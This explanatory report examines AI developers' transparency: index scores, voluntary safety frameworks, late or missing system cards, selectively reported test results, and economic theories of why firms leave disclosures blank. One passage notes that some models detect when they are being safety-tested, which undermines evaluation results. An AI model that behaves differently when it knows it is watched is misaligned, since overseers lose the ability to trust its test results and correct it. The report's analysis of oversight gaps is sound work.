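| Energy | 570,000–760,000 kWh | A reference to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes |
| Carbon emissions | 200–300 tonnes of CO2 equivalent | The same reference |
| Hardware | 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips | About 1,500 chips, roughly 60% of them Nvidia |

AI21 first published the size of its training data through the index, according to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), so at least one disclosure that the index prompted was not repeated for the next model. The 2025 report still names AI21's cloud providers but omits how long training took. Without the training time, an outsider can't calculate the energy use from the number of chips.

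Other companies also began disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. It described in some detail how it enforced its usage policies for GPT-4 but disclosed much less about this in its documentation for o3. In its technical report for Llama 2, Meta listed the kinds of harmful output it wanted the model to avoid. It released no technical report or comparable list for Llama 4.

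Some lost points are weaker evidence of secrecy. Meta lost one because it disclosed the chip type and total chip hours for Llama 4 but not the number of chips, which it had disclosed for Llama 2. Total chip hours are more useful for estimating energy use. Mistral lost the open-weights point because its 2024 flagship model was open and its 2025 flagship was closed. Mistral did not hide this change in what it gives away.

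Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. This drop and the withdrawn answers suggest a real decline in transparency at several major developers, most clearly Meta and OpenAI, but they do not support a 17-point fall across the industry.

### Which companies disclose more

Several kinds of company scored above the rest in 2025, but some of the gaps are mostly due to IBM.

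| Group | Mean score | Mean of the other companies | Gap | Gap without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise-focused (4 companies) | 68.0 | 28.6 | 39.4 | 30.4 |
| Wrote their own report (7) | 54.1 | 25.0 | 29.1 | 22.3 |
| Released their flagship's weights (5) | 50.0 | 34.9 | 15.1 | 3.9 |
| Signed the EU code of practice, at least in part (8) | 45.0 | 33.8 | 11.2 | 4.1 |
| Based in the US (9) | 43.0 | 35.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |

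The gap for enterprise-focused companies is the largest, and it remains when IBM is excluded. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. A consumer choosing a chatbot has little use for a list of data sources. But the group has only four members, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39. Its high average may also partly reflect which companies took part. One company that declined to write a report said that this type of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. If more companies like that one had been scored, the group's results might be quite different.

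Companies that write their own reports may score higher for two reasons. A report lets a company reveal things that no search would find, such as how many people work on each part of a model, and secretive companies may decline to write one. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point, which fits the first explanation. To test the second, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as released code or a change log, where writing a report should make little difference. Companies that wrote reports still scored higher on these, with 4.6 points out of six against 3.5 for the others. Both explanations therefore seem to apply, though six indicators are a rough test.

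Whether a company releases a model's weights is a poor guide to how much else it will disclose. IBM and AI21 averaged about 80, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are much better known, averaged about 30. Similarly, Longpre and colleagues found that developers disclose less and less about the training data of popular downloadable models.

Signatories of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI scored higher than other companies in 2025, but the code cannot explain the difference because it appeared midway through the scoring. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. This is also uncertain, because without IBM and Writer the signatories would score slightly lower than the other companies.

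Thirteen companies are too few to separate these characteristics from one another. All four companies that focus on business customers wrote their own reports. They include the three top scorers, two of which also released their model's weights. Among the other nine companies, the gap between those that wrote reports and those that didn't is 11 points, compared with 29 across all 13, and only Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote reports. The researchers also chose companies for their importance, and ten of those they contacted are missing from the index. The results describe these 13 companies well, but they can't show that selling to businesses, or signing a code, makes a company more open.

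IBM's score of 95 also calls for some caution. Nearly all its answers follow the format of the sample answers the researchers supplied, so the score reflects careful preparation as well as openness. The Stanford centre and institute that house the index also have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say it did not affect the scoring. The full reports are public, so anyone can check.

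### Why the largest developers score in the middle

Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models. Their scores are close together, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, Amazon at 39, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

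The scores since 2023 give this reading some support. In 2023 the same five companies scored from 12 to 54. The gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowed to 19 points in 2024 and 15 in 2025, as Amazon rose from the bottom and Meta and OpenAI fell from the top. But Amazon's whole rise came in 2024, when companies first wrote their own reports, so it may owe more to the new method than to embarrassment.

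These companies' scores could cluster because of shared circumstances, even if none of the companies gave much thought to its rank. They compete to build the most capable models, so each has a reason to guard its methods, and several developers face copyright lawsuits over training data. They also have the staff to write detailed policies on acceptable use and model behavior, which earn many of the downstream points. The results fit this explanation, since Forum members scored well below the other companies on upstream indicators and slightly above them on downstream ones.

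Developers with similar totals can also disclose different things. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much the same information. They received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic earned 33 of the 35 points that OpenAI earned. Meta matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70 indicators. It was more open than they were about the model's size and architecture, and less open than most of them about risks and safeguards. DeepSeek, which is not a member, scored 32, so non-members can also score in the middle. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a single edition, which suggests that fear of a low rank did not strongly motivate at least one of the five.

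## What safety frameworks and safety reports leave out

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement with 16 AI companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Eight of the 16 signatories are among the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index.

### What the Seoul signatories promised

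In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. In its framework, a company should set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and say what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The signatories also agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.

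The text allows two exceptions to public transparency. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, which could cover a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen. It may also withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from revealing it would be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company makes that judgement itself and doesn't have to say that it has used an exception. It should still share the details with "trusted actors" such as its home government, "as appropriate", so a government may have seen information missing from the public document.

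The commitments name no specific tests and set no deadline for publishing a model's results. They cover only "frontier" models, roughly those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and in practice developers decide which of their models qualify. The text is stricter in saying that a company that changes its approach should publish its reasons, and that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

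The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more companies joined later. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted 12 signatories that had published the promised framework and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Two of the original signatories, IBM and Samsung, are on neither list.

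### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, from the research organisation SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, giving 780 scores in total. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises, such as "we will", score higher than discretionary ones, such as "we may consider".

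Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI second at 33% and a median of 18%. The "peer ceiling" in the table below is the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, who checks) | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
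| Risk treatment (security and safeguards) | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation (thresholds and limits) | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The order near the top depends on the weights. All four groups count equally, and Anthropic leads because of its governance score. On the other three groups, OpenAI averages 33% and Anthropic 29%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, but without governance it would fall behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

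The differences between individual criteria are larger and more useful:

| Commitment | Scores of the 12 companies |
|---|---|
| A procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model | 10 scored 50% or more |
| Publishing information about risks | 9 scored 50% or more |
| Halting work if safeguards fall short | 4 scored 50%, the rest 25% or less |
| Internal audit of risk management | 7 scored 0%; the highest was 50% |
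| Looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet | 9 scored 0%, the rest 10% or less |
| A measurable target for safeguards against misuse | None scored above 10% |
| Letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference | All scored 0% |

The highest single scores show that precise commitments are possible. Anthropic earned 100% for its testing schedule, which sets intervals by both time and computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, earned 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

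### Absent and vague commitments

Several companies say that outsiders may test their models or safeguards, but no framework commits a company to letting those outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression. A company could therefore publish the reassuring findings and withhold the rest.

xAI's commitment to halt a dangerous system is vague instead. The company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". That gives a reader something to find under the topic, but xAI could leave the system running without breaking its word, since "may" permits either choice and xAI would decide what counts as unjustifiable. Stelling and colleagues gave this commitment 50%, level with the best score on that criterion. The gap between 0% and 50% seems too wide here. Nobody can hold a company to a promise it never made, and a promise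 this loose is hardly easier to enforce.

OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is much easier to check. A model would cross it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. People could disagree about what counts as a generation, but the point of disagreement would be clear. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds of this kind, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful.

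A framework can also acknowledge a gap and explain it. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, because it considers the research on their likelihood immature. Critics may find that reason unconvincing, but giving it is closer to marking a field as withheld than to leaving it blank without comment. Cohere still scored no more than 10% for explaining its exclusions.

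### Is nuclear power the right comparison?

Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and they call the result an aspirational benchmark. Those industries developed their methods over decades, often by learning from accidents. An engineer can use the records of many similar valves to estimate how often one will fail, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks.

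This matters most for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. The benchmark's standard is a stated probability and severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. No company has published a tolerance that includes both. xAI and OpenAI give only severities. For misuse, xAI's is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

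The lack of accident data is only a partial excuse for not publishing a risk tolerance. A tolerance is a decision about how much risk to take, and a company can make and publish that decision before it can measure whether its models stay within the limit. The missing data is a better excuse for failing to prove that the planned safeguards would keep the risk below the limit.

The peer ceiling of 54% is a fairer guide to what companies could promise now, because it counts only commitments that at least one AI company has already made. Anthropic reaches about 63% of that ceiling, the median company a third and Cohere 15%. The ceiling is highest for governance, where companies can adopt practices from banks and airlines. Internal audit is an old practice that needs no advance in AI research, so the immaturity of the field is unlikely to explain the seven scores of zero. The ceiling for risk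 analysis is much lower, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

The peer ceiling may still be somewhat too high. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A company with less capable models may find it easy to promise strict controls that it doesn't expect to use.

Another problem with the comparison is that regulators can inspect the internal records of nuclear plants and airlines, so those companies don't need to prove everything in public documents. The SaferAI scores cover only published frameworks, so a company with strong private procedures and a thin framework would score badly. A company could also score too well, because it gets credit for describing a process even if the process is poor or the company doesn't follow it.

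### Promises that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them, and both weakened some commitments. xAI's version of February 2025 committed the company to external testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. The August version has no commitment to external testing, and says that xAI "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a number, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research. Its new version refers to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal oversight bodies with "appropriate governance function".

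xAI also dropped the specific capability thresholds in its February draft from the final version in August. The timing attracts suspicion because xAI had released Grok 4 in July, and its results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI may have removed the thresholds for that reason, or because it decided they were badly designed. Outsiders can't tell without a published explanation, which is presumably why the Seoul text asks companies to explain such changes.

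In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained its reasons at length, which lets readers dispute them. But the change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep within its thresholds. The SaferAI scores predate this change, so Anthropic's 34% applies to its May 2025 policy.

Since then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The index also found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the same index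 as evidence that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can lengthen its framework while weakening the commitments in it, for example by changing "will" to "may".

### Published safety results in China

The largest count so far of whether companies publish safety results for particular models covers Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the findings from a Reuters report.

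| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The 31 releases in the first row include the nine in the second. For the other 22, people could start using the model before they could read a safety result. Another 13 releases, those in neither the first nor the third row, had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. A release with only a general statement that the company tests its models for safety would presumably fall into this group.

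These figures count only published results, and the companies could have tested privately, as the China Economic Review account acknowledges. Outside testing also exists in China, where the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes its latest plans, which include tests of coding models, AI applications on smartphones and development platforms. This doesn't show that CAICT tested any particular one of the 813 releases, but it does mean that a count of published results can't be used to estimate how many models went untested.

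The broad denominator also makes the result look starker. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, 857 in total, so the count probably includes many small or specialised models for which a full safety report would be excessive. It also goes back to 2021, before system cards were common. Counting only each company's flagship models since 2024 would better measure current practice at the frontier.

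The figures also do not show that Chinese developers disclose less than Western ones, because SemiAnalysis' count has no Western equivalent. A similar review of every small model from Google or Meta might also find many without safety results. Z.ai and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, but most of the nine companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not, so they did not break them.

### Late and missing system cards

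Google, OpenAI and xAI did sign, and all three have since released major models without the usual safety report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the company had still not published a model card, and that critics saw this as a breach of pledges it had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. The accusation is debatable if judged by the Seoul text alone. The signatories agreed to report capabilities and limitations publicly, but the text sets no deadline, so a company can leave users without this information for weeks after launch and still argue that it kept its word.

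When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, a spokesperson said that it was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card. GPT-4.1 outperformed some existing models at programming, but it was not OpenAI's most advanced system. The reason is consistent with the Seoul commitments, which cover only frontier models. But it leaves the decision with OpenAI, and outsiders can't check whether a model is too weak to need a safety report without the kind of test results that the report would contain.

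xAI offered less. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted the contrast with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. xAI's representatives did not respond to Fortune's questions about whether a system card existed or would appear. This case is a clearer breach than Google's, because xAI had already committed in its own framework to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. xAI has since improved its documentation. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, describe Grok 4.6, a 2026 release, as the first Grok model with an extensive model card.

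On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.2 Pro without its own system card, and the post traces the pattern back to at least o3-pro.

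The post's title claims more than its evidence supports. The text says only that, to the best of its writers' knowledge, Pro was released without safety tests, and OpenAI may have run tests that it did not publish. The company might also regard the Thinking card as covering both models, if Pro is essentially the same model with more computing time for each answer. That would be a weak reason for leaving out the results, because extra computing time can also improve performance on dangerous tasks. A short table comparing the two models would settle the matter. OpenAI's safety disclosures have also led to a dispute over whether it complied with California law.

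A count of missing cards is a poor measure of missing safety information. Neither GPT-4.1 nor GPT-5.4 Pro had its own card, but OpenAI considered GPT-4.1 to be below the frontier, while GPT-5.4 Pro was at or near the top of the field.

### Selective results inside a filled section

A developer can also publish a long system card on time and still choose what readers learn. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards, along with related release pages and evaluation reports, totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some devoted most of their space to capability tests, others to safety tests or the model's behaviour. The number of numerical results ranged from a handful to dozens.

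ParcelSort, the invented email sorter from the first section, can illustrate three ways that results become hard to compare. Suppose its developer releases a second version.

| What changed | First card | Second card | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test | 91% on 8,000 emails; 78% on short ones | 94% on 5,000 new emails | Whether the new emails are easier, and how the model does on short ones |
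| The settings | One attempt per email | Best of three attempts | Whether the model improved or just had more chances |
| The model version | Tested the released version | Tested a version from a month before release | Whether the released version performs as well |

Even if every figure in the second card is accurate, chance alone can make the selection misleading. Suppose a developer gives a model ten equally hard tests of 200 questions each, and its true accuracy is 70% on all of them. The scores will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200), or about 3.2 percentage points, and the best of the ten will average about 75%. A developer that publishes only the best result will typically overstate the model's accuracy by about five points.

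Developers often have good reasons to change tests. Campsie and colleagues found that the scores of leading models on several familiar benchmarks now cluster near the maximum, where a small difference means little. A harder test is more informative about the new model, but its scores can't be compared with the old model's scores on the earlier test. Developers can preserve the comparison by running both tests on both models for one release, or by keeping the old test in an appendix.

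A broad heading can also hide an untested subject. In its section on biological and chemical risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on biology, with no internal or external tests for chemical risk. The biological tests were substantial and included long virology tasks, so a checklist with one box for both risks would show that box as filled.

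Differences in test settings are harder to spot. Campsie and colleagues found that companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, subsets of tasks, tools or amounts of reasoning. Many of these differences may come from separate teams using their own software, and the comparison doesn't show that any company chose its settings to make its model look better. But readers can only adjust for settings that the company discloses.

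Generous tools and repeated attempts raise a model's score both on coding benchmarks and on tests of whether it can help build a weapon, but a high score on a weapons test suggests the model is dangerous. A company that wanted a reassuring safety result would therefore test with few tools and little effort. One criterion in the SaferAI assessment is whether a framework commits its developer to testing as thoroughly as a realistic attacker would. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero.

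Even thorough test settings may not give a representative result if the model detects that it is being tested. Campsie and colleagues point out that Anthropic has reported this behaviour in its models and acknowledged that it reduces confidence in the results. This disclosure makes Anthropic's safety scores look less certain than those of a company that never checked for the behaviour, even though that company has weaker evidence.

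*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, suggests a stricter test for system cards than counting results. A reader should be able to trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a company reports that its model refused 98% of harmful requests and concludes that the model is safe to release, the reader still needs to know what happened in the other 2% of cases and why the company found that acceptable.

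The version tested matters because developers often keep training or adjusting a model until shortly before launch. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with running its final safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released. Without such a statement, readers can't be sure the results apply to the released model. Results can also go out of date after release, when users give the model new tools or developers train it further. Microsoft promises in its framework to run a new evaluation at least every six months to account for such improvements, but seven of the 12 frameworks scored 10% or less on their handling of these improvements.

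## How readers should treat a blank, and how they do

Readers who find a blank in a model card or a safety report can assume that it hides something bad. Economists have shown that buyers who treat sellers this way can force all but the worst firms to disclose, even when no law requires it. This result is called unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

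Blanks are common in AI documentation. They would be rare if all of the argument's assumptions held, so at least one must be false. What a reader should conclude from a blank depends on which assumption is false.

### The unraveling argument

Suppose many developers each have one model, and the models' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its model's score and can publish it or leave the field blank, but can't lie. Readers value a model at its published score. If the field is blank, they value the model at the average score of all models with blank fields. Every developer wants the highest valuation it can get.

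If no developer disclosed, readers would value each model at 50, so developers with models above 50 would gain by disclosing. The undisclosed models would then lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so developers with models above 25 would disclose too. The average would keep halving until only developers with models of quality 0 had nothing to gain. Readers who understand this assume that a model has a quality of 0 if its developer leaves a blank.

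Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a general proof that doesn't assume an even spread of quality. The average of a varied group is always lower than its best member. So if readers value each undisclosed model at the true average of all undisclosed models, at least one developer would gain by disclosing, and the process can't stop until nearly every developer has disclosed.

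*Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) lists four main assumptions behind this result, and adds in a footnote that firms must care about readers' valuations and that readers must interpret disclosures the same way.

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Readers know that every developer has the information | A developer with a bad result can pass for one with no result |
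| Disclosure costs nothing | Weaker developers stay silent to save the cost |
| Readers can trust what developers disclose | A good developer can't prove that it is good |
| Developers and readers correctly anticipate each other's choices | Readers overrate silence, or developers misjudge how readers will react |
| Developers care what readers think, and readers want the same thing | Some developers ignore readers, and others can't tell what would impress them |

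### Costs, ignorance and trusting readers

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost of disclosure. Call the cost c and the cutoff t, so that developers below t stay silent. The silent models average t/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way, getting t − c if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If disclosing loses a developer 10 points, developers below 20 stay silent and readers correctly value a blank at 10. If it loses them 50 or more, nobody discloses and a blank means only that the model is average.

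A cost doesn't always stop unraveling, however. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure can survive if the cost varies with quality, or if terrible outcomes are common enough to make silence alarming. Suppose, on the same scale, that disclosure costs a developer a tenth of its model's quality, perhaps because rivals learn more from better models. A developer at the cutoff t keeps 0.9t by disclosing and gets only t/2 by staying silent, so the cutoff falls to zero. A good reason for secrecy therefore explains a blank only if the cost is also large for developers with poor results.

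Ronald Dye's 1985 model, which Jung and Kwon developed further in 1988, has no cost at all. Instead, a share p of developers has no information and can't prove it. These developers' models average 50. The silent group also contains the informed developers below t, who make up (1 − p)t/100 of all developers and average t/2. The cutoff is where disclosing t is worth exactly as much as joining this mixed group:

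t = [50p + (1 − p)t²/200] ÷ [p + (1 − p)t/100]

Multiplying out gives:

(1 − p)t²/200 + pt − 50p = 0

The equation simplifies to t = 100√p ÷ (1 + √p), so the cutoff is about 31 if a fifth of developers have no information and about 41 if half have none. The share of all developers who leave the field blank is √p.

When a few developers have nothing to report, many more can therefore conceal a low number by leaving the field blank. If 1% of developers have nothing to report, then 10% leave the field blank, and nine in ten of those are concealing a low number. If half have nothing to report, then about 71% leave it blank, and most of those have no number to conceal.

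Smith notes that the share p can also include people who don't care about their valuation. That describes many Hugging Face users, so a blank on one of their cards is weak evidence of anything. But a company that has just trained its flagship model certainly knows roughly how much computing power it used. Smith likewise says of companies in general that disclosure costs are the likelier explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information.

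Missing results by demographic group are harder to judge, because the developer may never have run the test, perhaps on purpose. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites a 1985 model in which sellers choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can later demand it.

Readers can also be the reason that unraveling fails. Suppose a share s of them takes every blank as average, and so values it at 50, while the rest correctly value it at t/2. If a developer cares about the average valuation across all readers, the cutoff is where:

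t = 50s + (1 − s)t/2, so t = 100s ÷ (1 + s)

If a fifth of readers are this trusting, developers below about 17 stay silent, and if half are, the cutoff is 33. It never rises above 50, because a developer with a better-than-average model gains by proving it even to the most trusting reader. The idea comes from Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's theory of "cursed equilibrium", in which people don't fully account for how other people's knowledge affects their actions. In Jin and colleagues' version, each reader's estimate is a weighted average of the right answer and the overall mean, which gives the same formula.

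Trusting readers also put honest developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that publishes a score of 30 looks worse to them than a rival that publishes nothing. Anthropic took a similar risk by reporting that its models can detect safety tests.

The three models can produce exactly the same pattern of silence. Each row below gives a cutoff of 20:

| Cause | Amount needed | True average of the silent models | Readers' valuation of a blank |
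|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure cost | 10 points | 10 | 10 |
| Developers with no information | 6.25% of developers | 20 | 20 |
| Trusting readers | 25% of readers | 10 | 50 for trusting readers, 10 for the rest |

An outsider who sees only that low numbers are missing can't tell these causes apart, but they harm different people. With a disclosure cost, readers can't distinguish a 5 from a 15, but their valuation is right on average. With uninformed developers, readers are also right on average, but they undervalue the models of honest developers who have nothing to report, because they can't tell them from models whose low scores were withheld. The honest developers' models average 50, and readers value them at 20. The last row is the only case where some readers systematically overrate the models with missing scores.

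Several causes can also operate at once. If disclosure costs 10 points and a fifth of developers are uninformed, the cutoff is about 42, compared with 20 for the cost alone and 31 for the lack of information alone. Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two by treating every obstacle as a cost that only the firm knows, so a firm with no information has an infinite cost of disclosure.

Their approach also helps explain why firms publish bad news. When Bertomeu and colleagues applied the model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found many negative surprises, which a single fixed cutoff would rule out. Their estimates suggest that disclosure costs are high on average and differ widely between firms, so a firm with a low cost may publish a result that another would hide. Smith suggests other motives, including a reputation for candour and the fear of lawsuits over news that comes out late.

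In all three models, a blank should lower a reader's estimate, or at most leave it at the average. Readers who ignore blanks will overrate developers with something to hide. But a blank seldom justifies assuming the worst, and treating every blank as a zero is unfair to developers that have real costs or nothing to report.

### Uncertain audiences, price competition and simple choices

A developer may also stay silent because it doesn't know what its audience wants, as Philip Bond and Yao Zeng explain in *Silence is Safest* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Suppose a developer could publish how often its chatbot refuses borderline requests, but doesn't know whether the reader is a cautious regulator or a customer who is tired of refusals. A refusal rate of 90% might be worth 90 points to the regulator and 10 to the customer, while a rate of 55% would be worth 55 and 45. If the developer stays silent,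 both readers give it a middling valuation, so a developer that dislikes risk has most reason to hide an extreme result. This explanation requires both uncertainty about the audience and a dislike of risk. If the developer cared only about its average valuation, the usual argument would apply again. Bond and Zeng conclude that firms at both extremes stay silent, and they cite evidence that top business schools are the least likely to disclose their rankings and that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene grades. But a famous school may instead stay silent to set itself apart from middling schools that are eager to advertise.

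Price competition can lead even good developers to withhold results. *Strategic Information Disclosure* examines competing products with several attributes, sold to buyers with different tastes. With some combinations of tastes, better information makes buyers more sensitive to price and starts a price war. For example, two companies might sell speech-recognition models to customers who can't compare them and so stay with the one they know. If both companies published full results and the models turned out to be close substitutes, customers would switch for a small discount. Each company might therefore prefer to leave the field blank, whether its model was good or bad and even if disclosure were free.

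Rivals can also react to the content of a disclosure. According to Smith, good news about a firm's own technology tends to discourage competitors, which gives the firm a second reason to publish it, while good news about demand across the market tends to attract competitors. This fits the transparency index, where companies published capability results far more readily than usage figures, although the difference could have other causes.

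Unraveling can also fail when readers have only a few possible actions. The basic argument assumes that readers value a model slightly more for each extra point of quality, but a person looking at a model on Hugging Face mostly decides whether to use it. Suppose that person will use any model with an expected quality of at least 40, and expects a quality of 50 when the developer leaves a blank. A developer whose model has a quality of 90 then gains nothing by disclosing it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that earlier studies had found that limiting readers to a few actions can prevent full unraveling.

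A developer also can't distinguish itself from worse ones if readers can't check its claims. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) points out that the classical result doesn't hold when information is only partly verifiable. Outsiders can rerun a published benchmark on an open model, but they usually can't confirm a description of the training data, so a developer with unusually clean data may get little credit for describing it.

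### How people judged silence in the laboratory

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a blank results from trusting readers, disclosure costs or ignorance. Jin and colleagues therefore built a game without disclosure costs or ignorance. The figures here come from the 2018 revision of their paper, which covers 324 people, mostly undergraduates, at a Harvard Business School laboratory.

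In each of 45 rounds, the computer paired participants at random and showed one of them, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5. Each number was equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or skip the report, at no cost either way. The other participant, the receiver, then guessed the number in steps of half a unit. With b as the secret number and a as the guess, the payments were:

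receiver's payment = 110 − 20|b − a|^1.4

sender's payment = 110 − 20|5 − a|^1.4

Receivers earned more when they guessed accurately, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. According to the instructions, an empty message area meant the sender had chosen not to report. If unraveling worked, senders would report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw a blank.

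Some groups kept the same roles throughout, and in others the roles changed at random. One set of groups also received feedback after every round, including the secret number and the receiver's guess.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Senders who withheld a 1 | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Senders who withheld a 2 | 58% | 57% | 50% |
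| Senders who withheld a 3 | 18% | 22% | 15% |
| Senders who withheld a 4 or 5 | 4% | 7% | 5% |
| Average number behind a blank | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess for a blank | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Receivers understood that a blank was bad news, since their guesses were well below the overall average of 3. But without feedback, they still guessed about half a unit too high, which made it profitable for senders to withhold a 2.

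The average guess without feedback was about 40% of the way from the right answer to the overall mean. Putting s = 0.4 into the formula for trusting readers gives a cutoff of about 29 on the 0–100 scale. The conversion is rough, because the game had five numbers and its players varied widely. But it suggests that readers' misjudgement alone could keep a substantial share of poor results undisclosed.

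When asked afterwards what receivers had guessed for blanks, senders in the fixed-role groups said 2.27 on average, which was almost exactly right. Receivers were worse at judging senders. They thought senders had reported about 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was 42%, so they overestimated the chance that a blank stood for a decent number. Many people were naive as receivers even though they had chosen shrewdly as senders.

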